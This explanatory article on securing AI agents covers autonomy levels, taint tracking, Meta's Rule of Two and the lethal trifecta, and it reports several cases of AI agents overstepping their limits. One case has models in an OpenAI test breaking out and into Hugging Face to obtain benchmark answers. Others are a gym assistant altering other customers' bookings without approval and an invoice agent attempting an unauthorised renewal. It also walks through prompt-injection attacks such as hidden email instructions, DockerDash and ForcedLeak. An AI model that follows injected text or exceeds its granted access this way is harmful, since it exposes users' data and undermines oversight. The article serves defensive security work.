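# How autonomy and tool combinations change the security risk of AI integrations

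## AI integrations, tool calls and blast radius

An AI integration connects a language model to other software so that the model can read data or cause actions. Without one, a chatbot can only return text to the user. If a company connects the same model to its mailbox and payment system, the model's output can send an email or move money. Tools are the functions outside the model that its output can trigger to do this work. An agent is a system in which the model repeatedly chooses a tool and receives the result before choosing again.

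Attackers can manipulate AI integrations, and models also make mistakes without an attacker. The damage depends a good deal on two design choices, autonomy and tool composability. Autonomy is the degree to which the model, rather than fixed code or a person, decides which steps to take and when to stop. Tool composability is the ability of one tool's output to become another tool's input, as when the text of a private file ends up in an outgoing email. The blast radius is the harm that is still possible after security controls are applied.

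### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a support assistant what customer 4172 is complaining about. The application has already added the developers' instructions and a list of tools to the model's input, with a name, a plain-English description and the parameters for each tool. Instead of answering, the model outputs a short structured request such as `{"tool": "get_case", "arguments": {"customer_id": 4172}}`. This request is only text in an agreed format, so nothing has happened outside the model yet.

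Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call the harness, then parses the request and runs the matching function. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes the harness as the layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment, and warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. To access the customer database, the function presents a credential, a key or token that the database accepts as proof of identity. The database checks the credential but receives none of the conversation, so it cannot distinguish a request that serves the employee's question from one that serves somebody else. If the credential opens every customer's file, any request the model writes can open them all.

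The harness then adds the text of the case to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may answer or emit another request. A task with three tool calls in a row takes at least four runs of the model, and the input grows each time.

According to NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, harm usually happens when something downstream acts on the model's output. Defenders can therefore filter what enters the input, refuse certain requests in the harness, or narrow what the credential permits. Narrowing the credential applies least privilege, the old security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. OpenAI recommends using credentials that expire quickly and cover a single task, storing longer-lived ones outside the model's input, and checking permissions separately at the system that the action affects.

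### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives the developers' instructions, the employee's question, the tool descriptions and the customer's complaint as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, and training teaches models to give the developers' instructions more weight than the contents of a retrieved document. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's architecture enforces it.

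Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs used to paste a user's input straight into a command, so an attacker who typed part of a command into a web form could take over the query. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. A model has to read the complaint to summarise it, so the complaint's text enters the same input as the instructions the model is supposed to follow.

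Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. NVIDIA separates direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and mostly affects their own session, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in content that the model will read on behalf of other people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model in September, gives an example of indirect injection. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages to be sent to an outside address. When the recipient later asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not a password or an account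 on the victim's system.

### Three patterns of integration

Integrations differ in how much of a tool call the developers settle before the system runs.

In a **scripted integration**, the developers' code fixes which calls happen and in what order, and the model only fills in content. For example, a program might fetch the day's support cases every night, have a model write one sentence about each, and save the sentences in a report. An injected instruction can corrupt a sentence but cannot add a step, because the model does not choose the steps.

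A fixed workflow gives real but partial protection. NVIDIA describes an attack on a question-answering application that always retrieves documents, passes them to a model and displays the answer. The attacker writes a post on a developer forum that the application indexes, and uses invisible characters to hide instructions in it. When another user asks about the same topic, the application retrieves the post along with internal documents. The model never chooses a tool, but it encodes those documents into a web address in its answer. When the page displays the answer, the user's browser loads the address, which sends the data to the attacker's server.

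With a **model-generated API call**, the model itself writes a request to an interface that the developers knew in advance. (An API is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other software.) The model can write the request as arguments, a query or a program. For example, when a manager asks for all refunds above $500 in March, the model writes a database query and the harness runs it. The developers chose the database but have never seen this query. The model could also write a query that deletes the refunds table, and unless the harness checks for it, only the credential's permissions can prevent the deletion.

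A **runtime-discovered tool** is one whose name, description and parameters the model first receives from a server while the system is running. For example, when an employee connects a calendar service to an assistant, the service may supply a tool named `create_event`, which the model can use immediately. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The tool's description becomes part of the model's input, but the assistant's developers may never have read it, and it can change later. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and advises companies to block newly exposed actions until the responsible owner has reviewed them.

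Real systems mix these patterns. A scripted pipeline may hand one step to an agent that writes its own queries and uses tools from an MCP server.

Autonomy determines how far a system gets before anyone else can intervene, and it is a separate choice from the pattern, which determines what developers can inspect beforehand. A model that writes database queries may write one, show it to an analyst and stop, or it may run forty in a row on the same database with nobody watching. An assistant that discovers many of its tools at runtime can still wait for a person's approval before every call.

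### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments:

- The **reachable surface** is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

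Its example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent has a broad reachable surface because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If the company requires a person to approve each message, that limits only the sending. The agent has already read the sensitive records by the time the approval screen appears, and its other permitted paths stay open. For instance, if the agent can also fetch web pages, a manipulated model could put a customer's details in a URL and request it without triggering an approval screen. The maximum completed effect is then a disclosure, not the unsent draft that a team looking only at the send button would assume. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both the data an agent can read and the routes by which data can leave.

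Under least privilege, this agent's credential covers only the case it is working on, so a malicious complaint can expose only that case, even if the model follows the injected text exactly. A credential for the whole customer table would put every customer inside the blast radius.

In a second example from the same guide, the measures are in a better state. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request (a proposed change that waits for review). The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Even if the model complies, repository rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent has no authority to merge anything. The attack wastes some time and perhaps produces a bad proposal, but it does not reach the running product.

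Blast radius also has to cover errors that involve no attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it to continue its work. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, every component would permit the payment and a credential check would find nothing wrong, even though nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract. Conventional software would have stopped because renewal lies outside its rules, and an employee would have asked a manager.

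### Likelihood and repeated exposure

None of these measures gives the odds that an attack succeeds. That is a separate quantity, and small values of it can mislead.

If a model follows 0.1% of the injected instructions it encounters, and the exposures are independent, it resists all of *n* exposures with probability 0.999^*n*. The chance that at least one injection succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 63% for 1,000 exposures. The chance passes 50% at 693 exposures and 95% at about 3,000. For a model that follows one tenth as many injected instructions (0.01%), the chance is roughly 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000.

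This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but that assumption is weak. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the text works on one agent, it will probably work on many others that run the same model. For the same average success rate, this clustering lowers the chance that any attack succeeds but raises the number of victims when one does. That may well be worse for a company with an assistant in every mailbox.

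Repeated attacks on a single target are not independent either. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 85% by the tenth. Evidently, attacks succeed early in some situations and fail every time in others. The formula shows why a low success rate per attempt can still be unsafe, but it is not suitable for forecasting a particular deployment.

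### How well models resisted injection in late 2026

The 0.1% in the calculation is about what Anthropic reported for a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from the security-testing company Gray Swan. Other tests of the same model gave very different results.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
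| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts each | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios | Stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Graphical computer use, 14 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts each | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Fixed attacks, 10 attempts each | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the attackers. The benchmark replays attacks that people devised in public competitions, chosen because they worked across several models. In the adaptive tests, Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on the same scenarios it will face and allows it 200 tries at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the target system and risk detection with every try. The 57% is therefore a stress-test result. The 0.1% is also biased, because a fixed set of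 known attacks cannot include new ones.

In the coding tests, Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity content sent many of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1. All the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. Buyers of a product labelled Fable 5.1 may therefore be relying on Opus 4.8's resistance to attack whenever the filters redirect a request.

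The safeguards in the last column operate outside the model. Probes check tool results for text resembling an injection before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The safeguards help a lot in some settings but made no difference in the graphical test.

Attack success rates for other developers' models are mostly higher. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave way within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not exact, because the developers' products may or may not have had extra safeguards running. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who describe the competition behind the benchmark, counted 8,648 successful attacks in 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from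 0.5% to 8.5%.

OpenAI tests with its own automated attacker. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at about 0.05% for direct attacks by a hostile user and 3.77% for indirect attacks planted in a document, a roughly 75-fold difference. The article adds that these are rates in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

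The measured success rate of prompt injection attacks can vary even for one model on one benchmark. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. By September, Anthropic reported 4.8% with content filters on, using an edition of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

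Models released later in the autumn continued the trend unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. However, it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

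Better resistance to prompt injection is worth having because it reduces incidents and makes attacks harder, but it doesn't reduce what an agent can reach. An agent with a credential for the whole customer table still exposes the whole table if an injection succeeds. Expected harm is roughly the number of exposures times the success rate times the harm per success, so if a company switches to a model that is ten times more resistant and then gives it ten times as much untrusted mail to read, the expected harm stays the same. Resistance to injection also wouldn't have helped with the invoice agent, which wasn't following hidden instructions when it tried to sign a contract. NVIDIA tells designers to "assume prompt injection" and to build narrow tools, with a check before any sensitive action.

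## Autonomy and traceable data flow: NVIDIA's four levels

A company that assumes some injection will succeed needs to know where the injected text could go next. In February 2025, NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* proposed sorting AI systems into four levels, numbered 0 to 3, by how freely the model picks the next step. The more freely it picks, the harder it is to work out where the text could go.

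### Four levels and the paths they allow

At level 0, a user's request leads to a single call to a model, and the answer goes back to the user. A level 1 system makes several calls in an order that neither the user's input nor the model's output can change. Scripted integrations, such as the nightly program that summarises support cases, are at this level.

At level 2 the model makes choices only at points the developers fixed beforehand. For example, it might pick which of two databases to search. No choice leads back to an earlier step. At level 3 the model works in a loop. It decides whether, when and how to call each tool, can revise its plan after any result, and decides when to stop.

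For example, a security reviewer might assess a support assistant with five tools. Three return the company's own data (the product manual, stock levels and delivery dates), one reads customer messages, and one sends email. Customer messages are untrusted because anybody can write one, and the email tool is sensitive because it can send data out of the company.

If the developers build the assistant as a fixed chain, it has one path, which they can read through in a few minutes. If they instead let the model decide, while answering an employee's question, whether to open the customer's message and later whether to email the answer or only display it, there are 2 × 2 = 4 paths. Only the path that opens the message and then sends an email takes untrusted text to a sensitive tool. Ten yes/no decisions would give 1,024 paths, which would be tedious to check by hand but easy to check with a program.

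Now put the same five tools in a loop and allow up to six calls, in any order and with repeats. There are 5 possible sequences of one call, 25 of two calls, and so on:

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530

A limit of ten calls allows about 12.2 million sequences, and no limit allows infinitely many. These figures count only the order of the tools. Each email can also have any recipient and text, so the number of different runs is far larger.

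NVIDIA attributes the difficulty of level 3 to this exponential growth. Growth matters, but so does the fact that any tool can follow any other in an unrestricted loop. A reviewer therefore always has to conclude that untrusted text might reach a certain tool, whereas at level 2 the reviewer can sometimes show that it never does. A laptop could list 19,530 sequences in under a second, but the list wouldn't help much because it wouldn't rule out any path between tools.

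In the example, 6,333 of the 19,530 sequences, or about a third, read a customer's message at some point before sending an email. (Of the 5^*n* sequences with exactly *n* calls, 4^*n* never read a message and *n* × 4^(*n*−1) read one but send no email afterwards. Subtracting both and adding up the results for one to six calls gives 6,333.)

Tools discovered at run time make the review harder still, since developers cannot trace data through a tool they have not seen.

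### Taint tracking in a chain and in a loop

Taint tracking is a standard way to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools. The system marks untrusted data and everything derived from it, then applies a rule when marked data is about to reach a sensitive tool. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source of untrusted data as any tool whose result may contain attacker-controlled content, such as a web search, and a sink, or sensitive tool, as any tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends email or executes code. In the version NVIDIA describes, the system marks the whole run once untrusted data has entered, then either blocks sensitive tools or requires a person to authorise each use.

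At level 1, developers can trace the data flow on paper. Suppose a model summarises a customer's message and then, with the message still in its input, writes a stock report that the program emails. The message could corrupt the report. If the program sends the report before opening the message, the message can't affect the report. NVIDIA notes that reordering the steps is often enough at this level. At level 2, developers can concentrate on the paths that connect a source to a sink. In the example with two decisions, only one of the four paths does this, so the other three need no extra safeguard.

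At level 3, NVIDIA considers taint tracing almost intractable in the general case. Untrusted text that enters on one turn of the loop can influence any call the model makes afterward.

Conventional taint trackers follow a value as a program copies it from one place in memory to another, but a language model leaves no such trail. Cai and colleagues built test cases around three ways a tracker can lose track of data. In one, a web page contains instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in polished language, so a tracker that looks for matching text finds nothing. In another, the agent stores a confidential forecast on day 1 and writes it into a report on day 4, when a tracker that follows only a single session has no record of where the forecast came from.

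In the remaining and most difficult case, a poisoned search result contains text saying that company procedure requires the agent to send all its results to an outside address before running any code. The agent obeys and calls a different tool from the one it would otherwise have used. The attacker's text changed the agent's decision, but the data sent out may contain none of that text, so inspecting the data would reveal little.

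Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, reconstructs these trails from an agent's logs, partly by removing the suspect text and testing whether the model would still have made the same call. It found 93.5% of the flows in a benchmark of 400 scenarios that the researchers built for the purpose. Because it works only after the agent has acted, it can help an investigator find out why an email was sent but cannot prevent it from being sent.

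A live system can use a cruder rule. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk by two NVIDIA security researchers, gives it as "once tainted, always untrusted". As soon as the model has read one untrusted item, the system treats everything the model produces afterwards as tainted. This rule requires no list of paths and would catch all 6,333 risky sequences in the example. It probably also explains why NVIDIA recommends taint tracing for level 3 after calling it almost intractable, because a system can easily mark a run as tainted when it happens, even if predicting where the taint will go is nearly impossible.

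The blunt rule stops a great deal of legitimate work. A support assistant reads and answers customers' messages, so nearly every useful run would trigger the rule. Systems that enforce data-flow rules can hide untrusted results from the model so that fewer runs become tainted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system.

### Controls for each level

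| Level | What the model decides | Can developers list the paths? | Controls NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, inference API | Only its answer | Yes, there is one call | Standard API security |
| 1, deterministic system | The content of each step | Yes, there is one path | Trace data flows by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data never enters sensitive tools |
| 2, weakly autonomous system | Which branch to take at fixed points | Yes | List the data flows, isolate or sanitise untrusted data, consider human approval of sensitive actions |
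| 3, fully autonomous system | Every step, and when to stop | Generally not | Taint tracing and mandatory sanitisation, consider human approval of sensitive actions |

For level 3, NVIDIA recommends sanitising untrusted data when the agent retrieves it, which means removing or neutralising anything dangerous in it. It also recommends taint tracing if possible and, as a last resort, human approval of every sensitive call. Which of these controls a system needs depends on how sensitive its tools are.

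The level 3 controls are weaker than the reordering available at level 1. A program can safely reduce a customer's message to a date or an order number, but if the agent needs the full text, a filter has to recognise instructions it may never have seen before. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a later report from the staff who attack agents to find their weaknesses, states that attackers routinely got past defences that relied on a prompt or on a second model acting as judge.

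Human approval has a different weakness in that users turn it off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they hadn't simply stopped watching. But an interruption can come after the harmful call. A security team that relies on approval before every sensitive action may therefore lose that control even if the agent's tools don't change.

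### Is autonomy itself the risk?

According to NVIDIA, the risk lies mostly in a system's tools rather than its autonomy level. A higher level means less predictable behaviour, which makes the effect of untrusted data harder to assess. A tool is potentially sensitive if it acts with a user's delegated authority or changes something physical. Without such a tool, an attacker who manipulates the model can mainly produce misinformation, however complicated the workflow.

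NVIDIA's later testing fits this view. Over six months, its red team found the same four failures in exploitable agents, whatever framework they used. The agents accepted requests from unauthorized people, had tools that could run arbitrary code, could connect to any outside address, and held passwords or keys in plain text. All four failures concern access and tools. However, the team reported no comparison with fixed pipelines, so its results cannot show that autonomy adds no risk. It also concluded that fully autonomous systems with enterprise credentials are "inherently risky", which attributes some of the risk to the combination of autonomy and credentials.

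Usage data also suggests that autonomy and risk are separate. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks of whether a system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This partly supports NVIDIA, but Claude scored each call in isolation, so an agent that reads a private file and then fetches a web page could look harmless on both calls.

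Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, argue for the opposite conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They hold that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. They collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports, then considered how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness. The paper is an ethical analysis, and they did not measure how often systems at different levels of autonomy caused harm.

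Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "risk". NVIDIA mostly considers what an attacker can make a system do. Mitchell and colleagues include anything that may hurt people, with or without an attacker, so they also count misplaced trust, lost jobs and false information, including the false answers that NVIDIA treats as the mild outcome.

The two sides also mean different things by "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues use it for a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. NVIDIA's level 3 corresponds to what Mitchell and colleagues call a multi-step agent, one step lower on their scale, where developers still control which functions exist and can block communication with outsiders. Their proposed ban therefore does not cover every level 3 system. NVIDIA also treats running model-written code as a serious tool risk, so the two sides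 disagree less about the systems Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit than their headlines suggest.

Other definitions of autonomy include tool access, which makes the question harder to settle. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, uses "executional autonomy" for the stage at which agents directly control tools. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines autonomy more broadly still, as the authority that can arise when one agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. Under such definitions, more autonomy almost automatically means more risk. NVIDIA's narrower definition is more useful to designers because it lets them consider removing a tool separately from removing the loop.

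The remaining substantive disagreement is about oversight. Mitchell and colleagues point to a 1980 incident in which computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. NVIDIA would stress that the weapons made the error dangerous, but it was the human check that prevented disaster. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that operations that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways, which is a fair objection to any review that grades tools one at a time. Meta's Rule of Two addresses the same problem by limiting which capabilities an agent may combine.

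### An autonomous agent with no sensitive tools

The clearest test of NVIDIA's claim is a fully autonomous agent that cannot do anything dangerous. An example is a level 3 agent that reads public web pages with no time limit and then writes a report, but cannot send messages, run code or open private files.

NVIDIA would call this agent relatively low-risk if somebody validates the report before using it. An attacker who plants a false page might make the report false. Mitchell and colleagues would answer that a false report is already a harm, because readers tend to trust a system that is usually right. They would add that an early error can carry through all the later steps. But a level 0 chatbot can mislead people too. A loop gives the agent more chances both to read a bad page and to check one page against another, and neither side has measured which effect is larger.

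For security in the narrow sense, NVIDIA is right about this case, but it is hard to find a real agent that fits it. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they probably have more "tools" than they think, and their diagram of places where a model's output can end up includes logs, long-term memory and the page displayed to the user. Even web access can send data out, because a web address can contain data. The agent is therefore harmless only if its input also contains no secrets. If a user pastes a confidential contract into the task, a manipulated agent could leak it through a web address.

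Very capable agents may also acquire access that nobody gave them. In July, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), described a test in which OpenAI measured the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary product. The models must also have had some way to act on software, so they had at least one sensitive tool in NVIDIA's sense.

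Still, a review of the access OpenAI intended to give them would have missed the route they took. A fixed chain of calls would not have searched for one. Autonomy does raise the risk here, because the more freely an agent can search for ways to finish its task, the less a reviewer can rely on the list of what it can reach. A more recent proposal, NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, partly accounts for this. It sorts agents by their authority, the harm they could do and the likelihood of adversarial behaviour, and requires the strongest isolation for frontier models running without guardrails.

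### How much autonomy to grant: the April 2026 guidance

Government agencies have given more cautious advice than either company's researchers. On April 30, 2026, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced joint guidance for organisations that build or use agents (NSA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with the NSA, the US agency CISA, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

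The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting with a small set of permitted actions, for example in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or behind a restricted API, and increasing access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should continuously evaluate agents to decide when to expand their scope and when to withdraw autonomy after failures. The guidance doesn't define numbered levels like NVIDIA's, or a score or trial period that would qualify an agent for more autonomy.

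It is more specific about approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's consent. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, need approval beforehand. The agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself, and explicit control flows that limit its planning. Those control flows would move a level 3 system back towards level 2 on NVIDIA's scale.

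The agencies accept parts of both positions in the dispute about autonomy and tools. They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce, and also that greater autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws, misconfigurations and incomplete oversight. In a scenario that illustrates the point about privileges, a company gives a patching agent broad write access across its devices' file systems. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. Removing its access to the logs would have prevented the deletion at any level of autonomy.

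An incident in August showed that the rule about low-risk tasks is harder to apply than it looks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, but the agent was able to alter other people's bookings. The joint guidance also recommends classifying an agent's individual actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would have been a better test in this case.

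## Dangerous tool combinations: Meta's Rule of Two and a survey of 12,230 tools

Grading an agent's actions one at a time might have stopped the gym assistant, but it misses harm that appears only when two harmless tools work together. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with two ordinary developer tools: a configuration auditor that reads a project's settings and a webhook sender that posts messages to a web address. Scanners that inspect each tool separately correctly clear both, since neither contains malicious code. But the tools share a workspace. If the auditor writes a password into a report there, an agent that has read an attacker's instructions can use the webhook sender to send the report to the attacker.

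Although each tool's permissions are reasonable for its own job, the agent holds all of them at once, and its model can pass text from any tool to any other.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
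- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An indirect injection in the untrusted content can then make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities, even if the model fully follows the injected text.

A single tool can supply more than one capability. A tool that reads a mailbox returns private messages and also brings in untrusted content, because anybody can email the user. GitHub's official MCP server had all three capabilities. It could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image.

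By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of such attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. MCP encourages people to combine tools from several suppliers, and they can't count on such a fix because no supplier controls the whole set.

Willison also thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a web page telling it to email out private data. The best models of late 2026 would usually refuse. When one doesn't, the data can be stolen only if the system has the whole trifecta.

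### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only stolen data. An injected instruction to delete a folder or pay a false invoice doesn't need to send any secrets out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, therefore widens the third capability to include any change of state, which means any action that alters something outside the model. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

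- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. If a task needs all three properties within one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

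The name comes from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for programmers working on the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They may combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019. Both rules assume that some attacks will get through, and both limit what an attacker can gain.

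Meta's main example is an email assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam message with instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties. Each configuration the rule permits stops the attack at a different step.

In the [BC] configuration, the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can still access the inbox and send mail freely, but the spam never enters its context. This protection depends on how well the bot's senders are checked. Mail from a friend's hijacked account would pass the check, and so would a malicious newsletter that a friend innocently forwards.

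In the [AC] configuration, the bot can read mail from anyone and send any message, but it has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment used for training. An attacker who takes full control of this bot gains nothing of value. The bot is also of little use as an email assistant, because it can't access the user's real inbox.

In the [AB] configuration, the bot reads everything but sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. The injected text can reach the model, and the bot may collect the private messages, but it cannot send them to the attacker. Most people who want an email assistant would probably choose this version.

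An [AB] design has to block every route by which data could leave, including less obvious ones such as opening a web address. Meta's travel assistant, another [AB] agent, asks the user to confirm each booking or payment. It may open only web addresses that trusted sources return, because an address it built itself could carry private data.

### Switching configurations within a session

An agent can switch configurations during a session. In Meta's example, it starts in [AC] and browses the internet without access to anything sensitive. When it later needs internal systems, it gains [B] and loses the ability to communicate.

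Meta calls this a one-way switch but doesn't explain the details. The switch is one-way because untrusted text stays in the model's context, so the agent keeps property [A] after losing its browser and becomes an [AB] agent. If the developers turned communication back on after the agent had read a customer's file, it would have the injected text, the private data and a way to send that data out at the same time.

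By the same reasoning, a [BC] agent that has been working on private files could open a stranger's email if it first loses its power to send messages or change anything. The model can't forget the files it has read, but the harness can withdraw its tools at any moment. The harness must be what removes them, because an agent merely told to stop sending email still has [C], and an injected instruction could make it start again.

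A new session restores the full choice of configurations only if no untrusted content carries over from earlier sessions. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos warns that an injection written into an agent's long-term memory survives a restart and loads again in every later session. Similarly, if the new session can read files that the agent saved while browsing, it has property [A] from the start.

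### When two properties are enough to do harm

Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule as the best practical advice then available, partly because researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere had broken 12 published defences, most with a success rate above 90%. But Willison then objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm without access to anything private, and that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

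Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes an attack called DockerDash that illustrates the objection. An attacker published a Docker image (a packaged program) with instructions hidden in its metadata. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. The attacker needed untrusted input and code execution, but did not have to steal a file.

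Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may write to and communicate with only systems that do not matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. On this reading, a developer's computer is a sensitive system, so Docker's assistant had all three properties and broke the rule. Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

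The reply saves the rule, but it means a team has to decide which systems matter before it can count properties. The team can only decide this by asking what damage an agent could do in each system, which is most of the work the rule was supposed to avoid. A gym's booking system, for example, hardly looks sensitive, but an assistant with access to it could remove somebody from a waiting list.

Ayzenberg's definition also concerns only the agent's own user. Meta's web research assistant is an [AC] design that fills in forms and sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary addresses. Its sandbox protects the user, but a manipulated assistant could still send spam to strangers, which Meta lists among the problems the rule does not solve.

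Property [A] is just as easy to misjudge. In an attack called ForcedLeak, which Help Net Security also describes, the attacker typed instructions into a public web form, and Salesforce's software saved them as a sales lead. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the lead, the agent queried sensitive records and sent them out through an image address. The agent had all three properties, but a designer who classed the company's own customer database as trusted would have counted only two.

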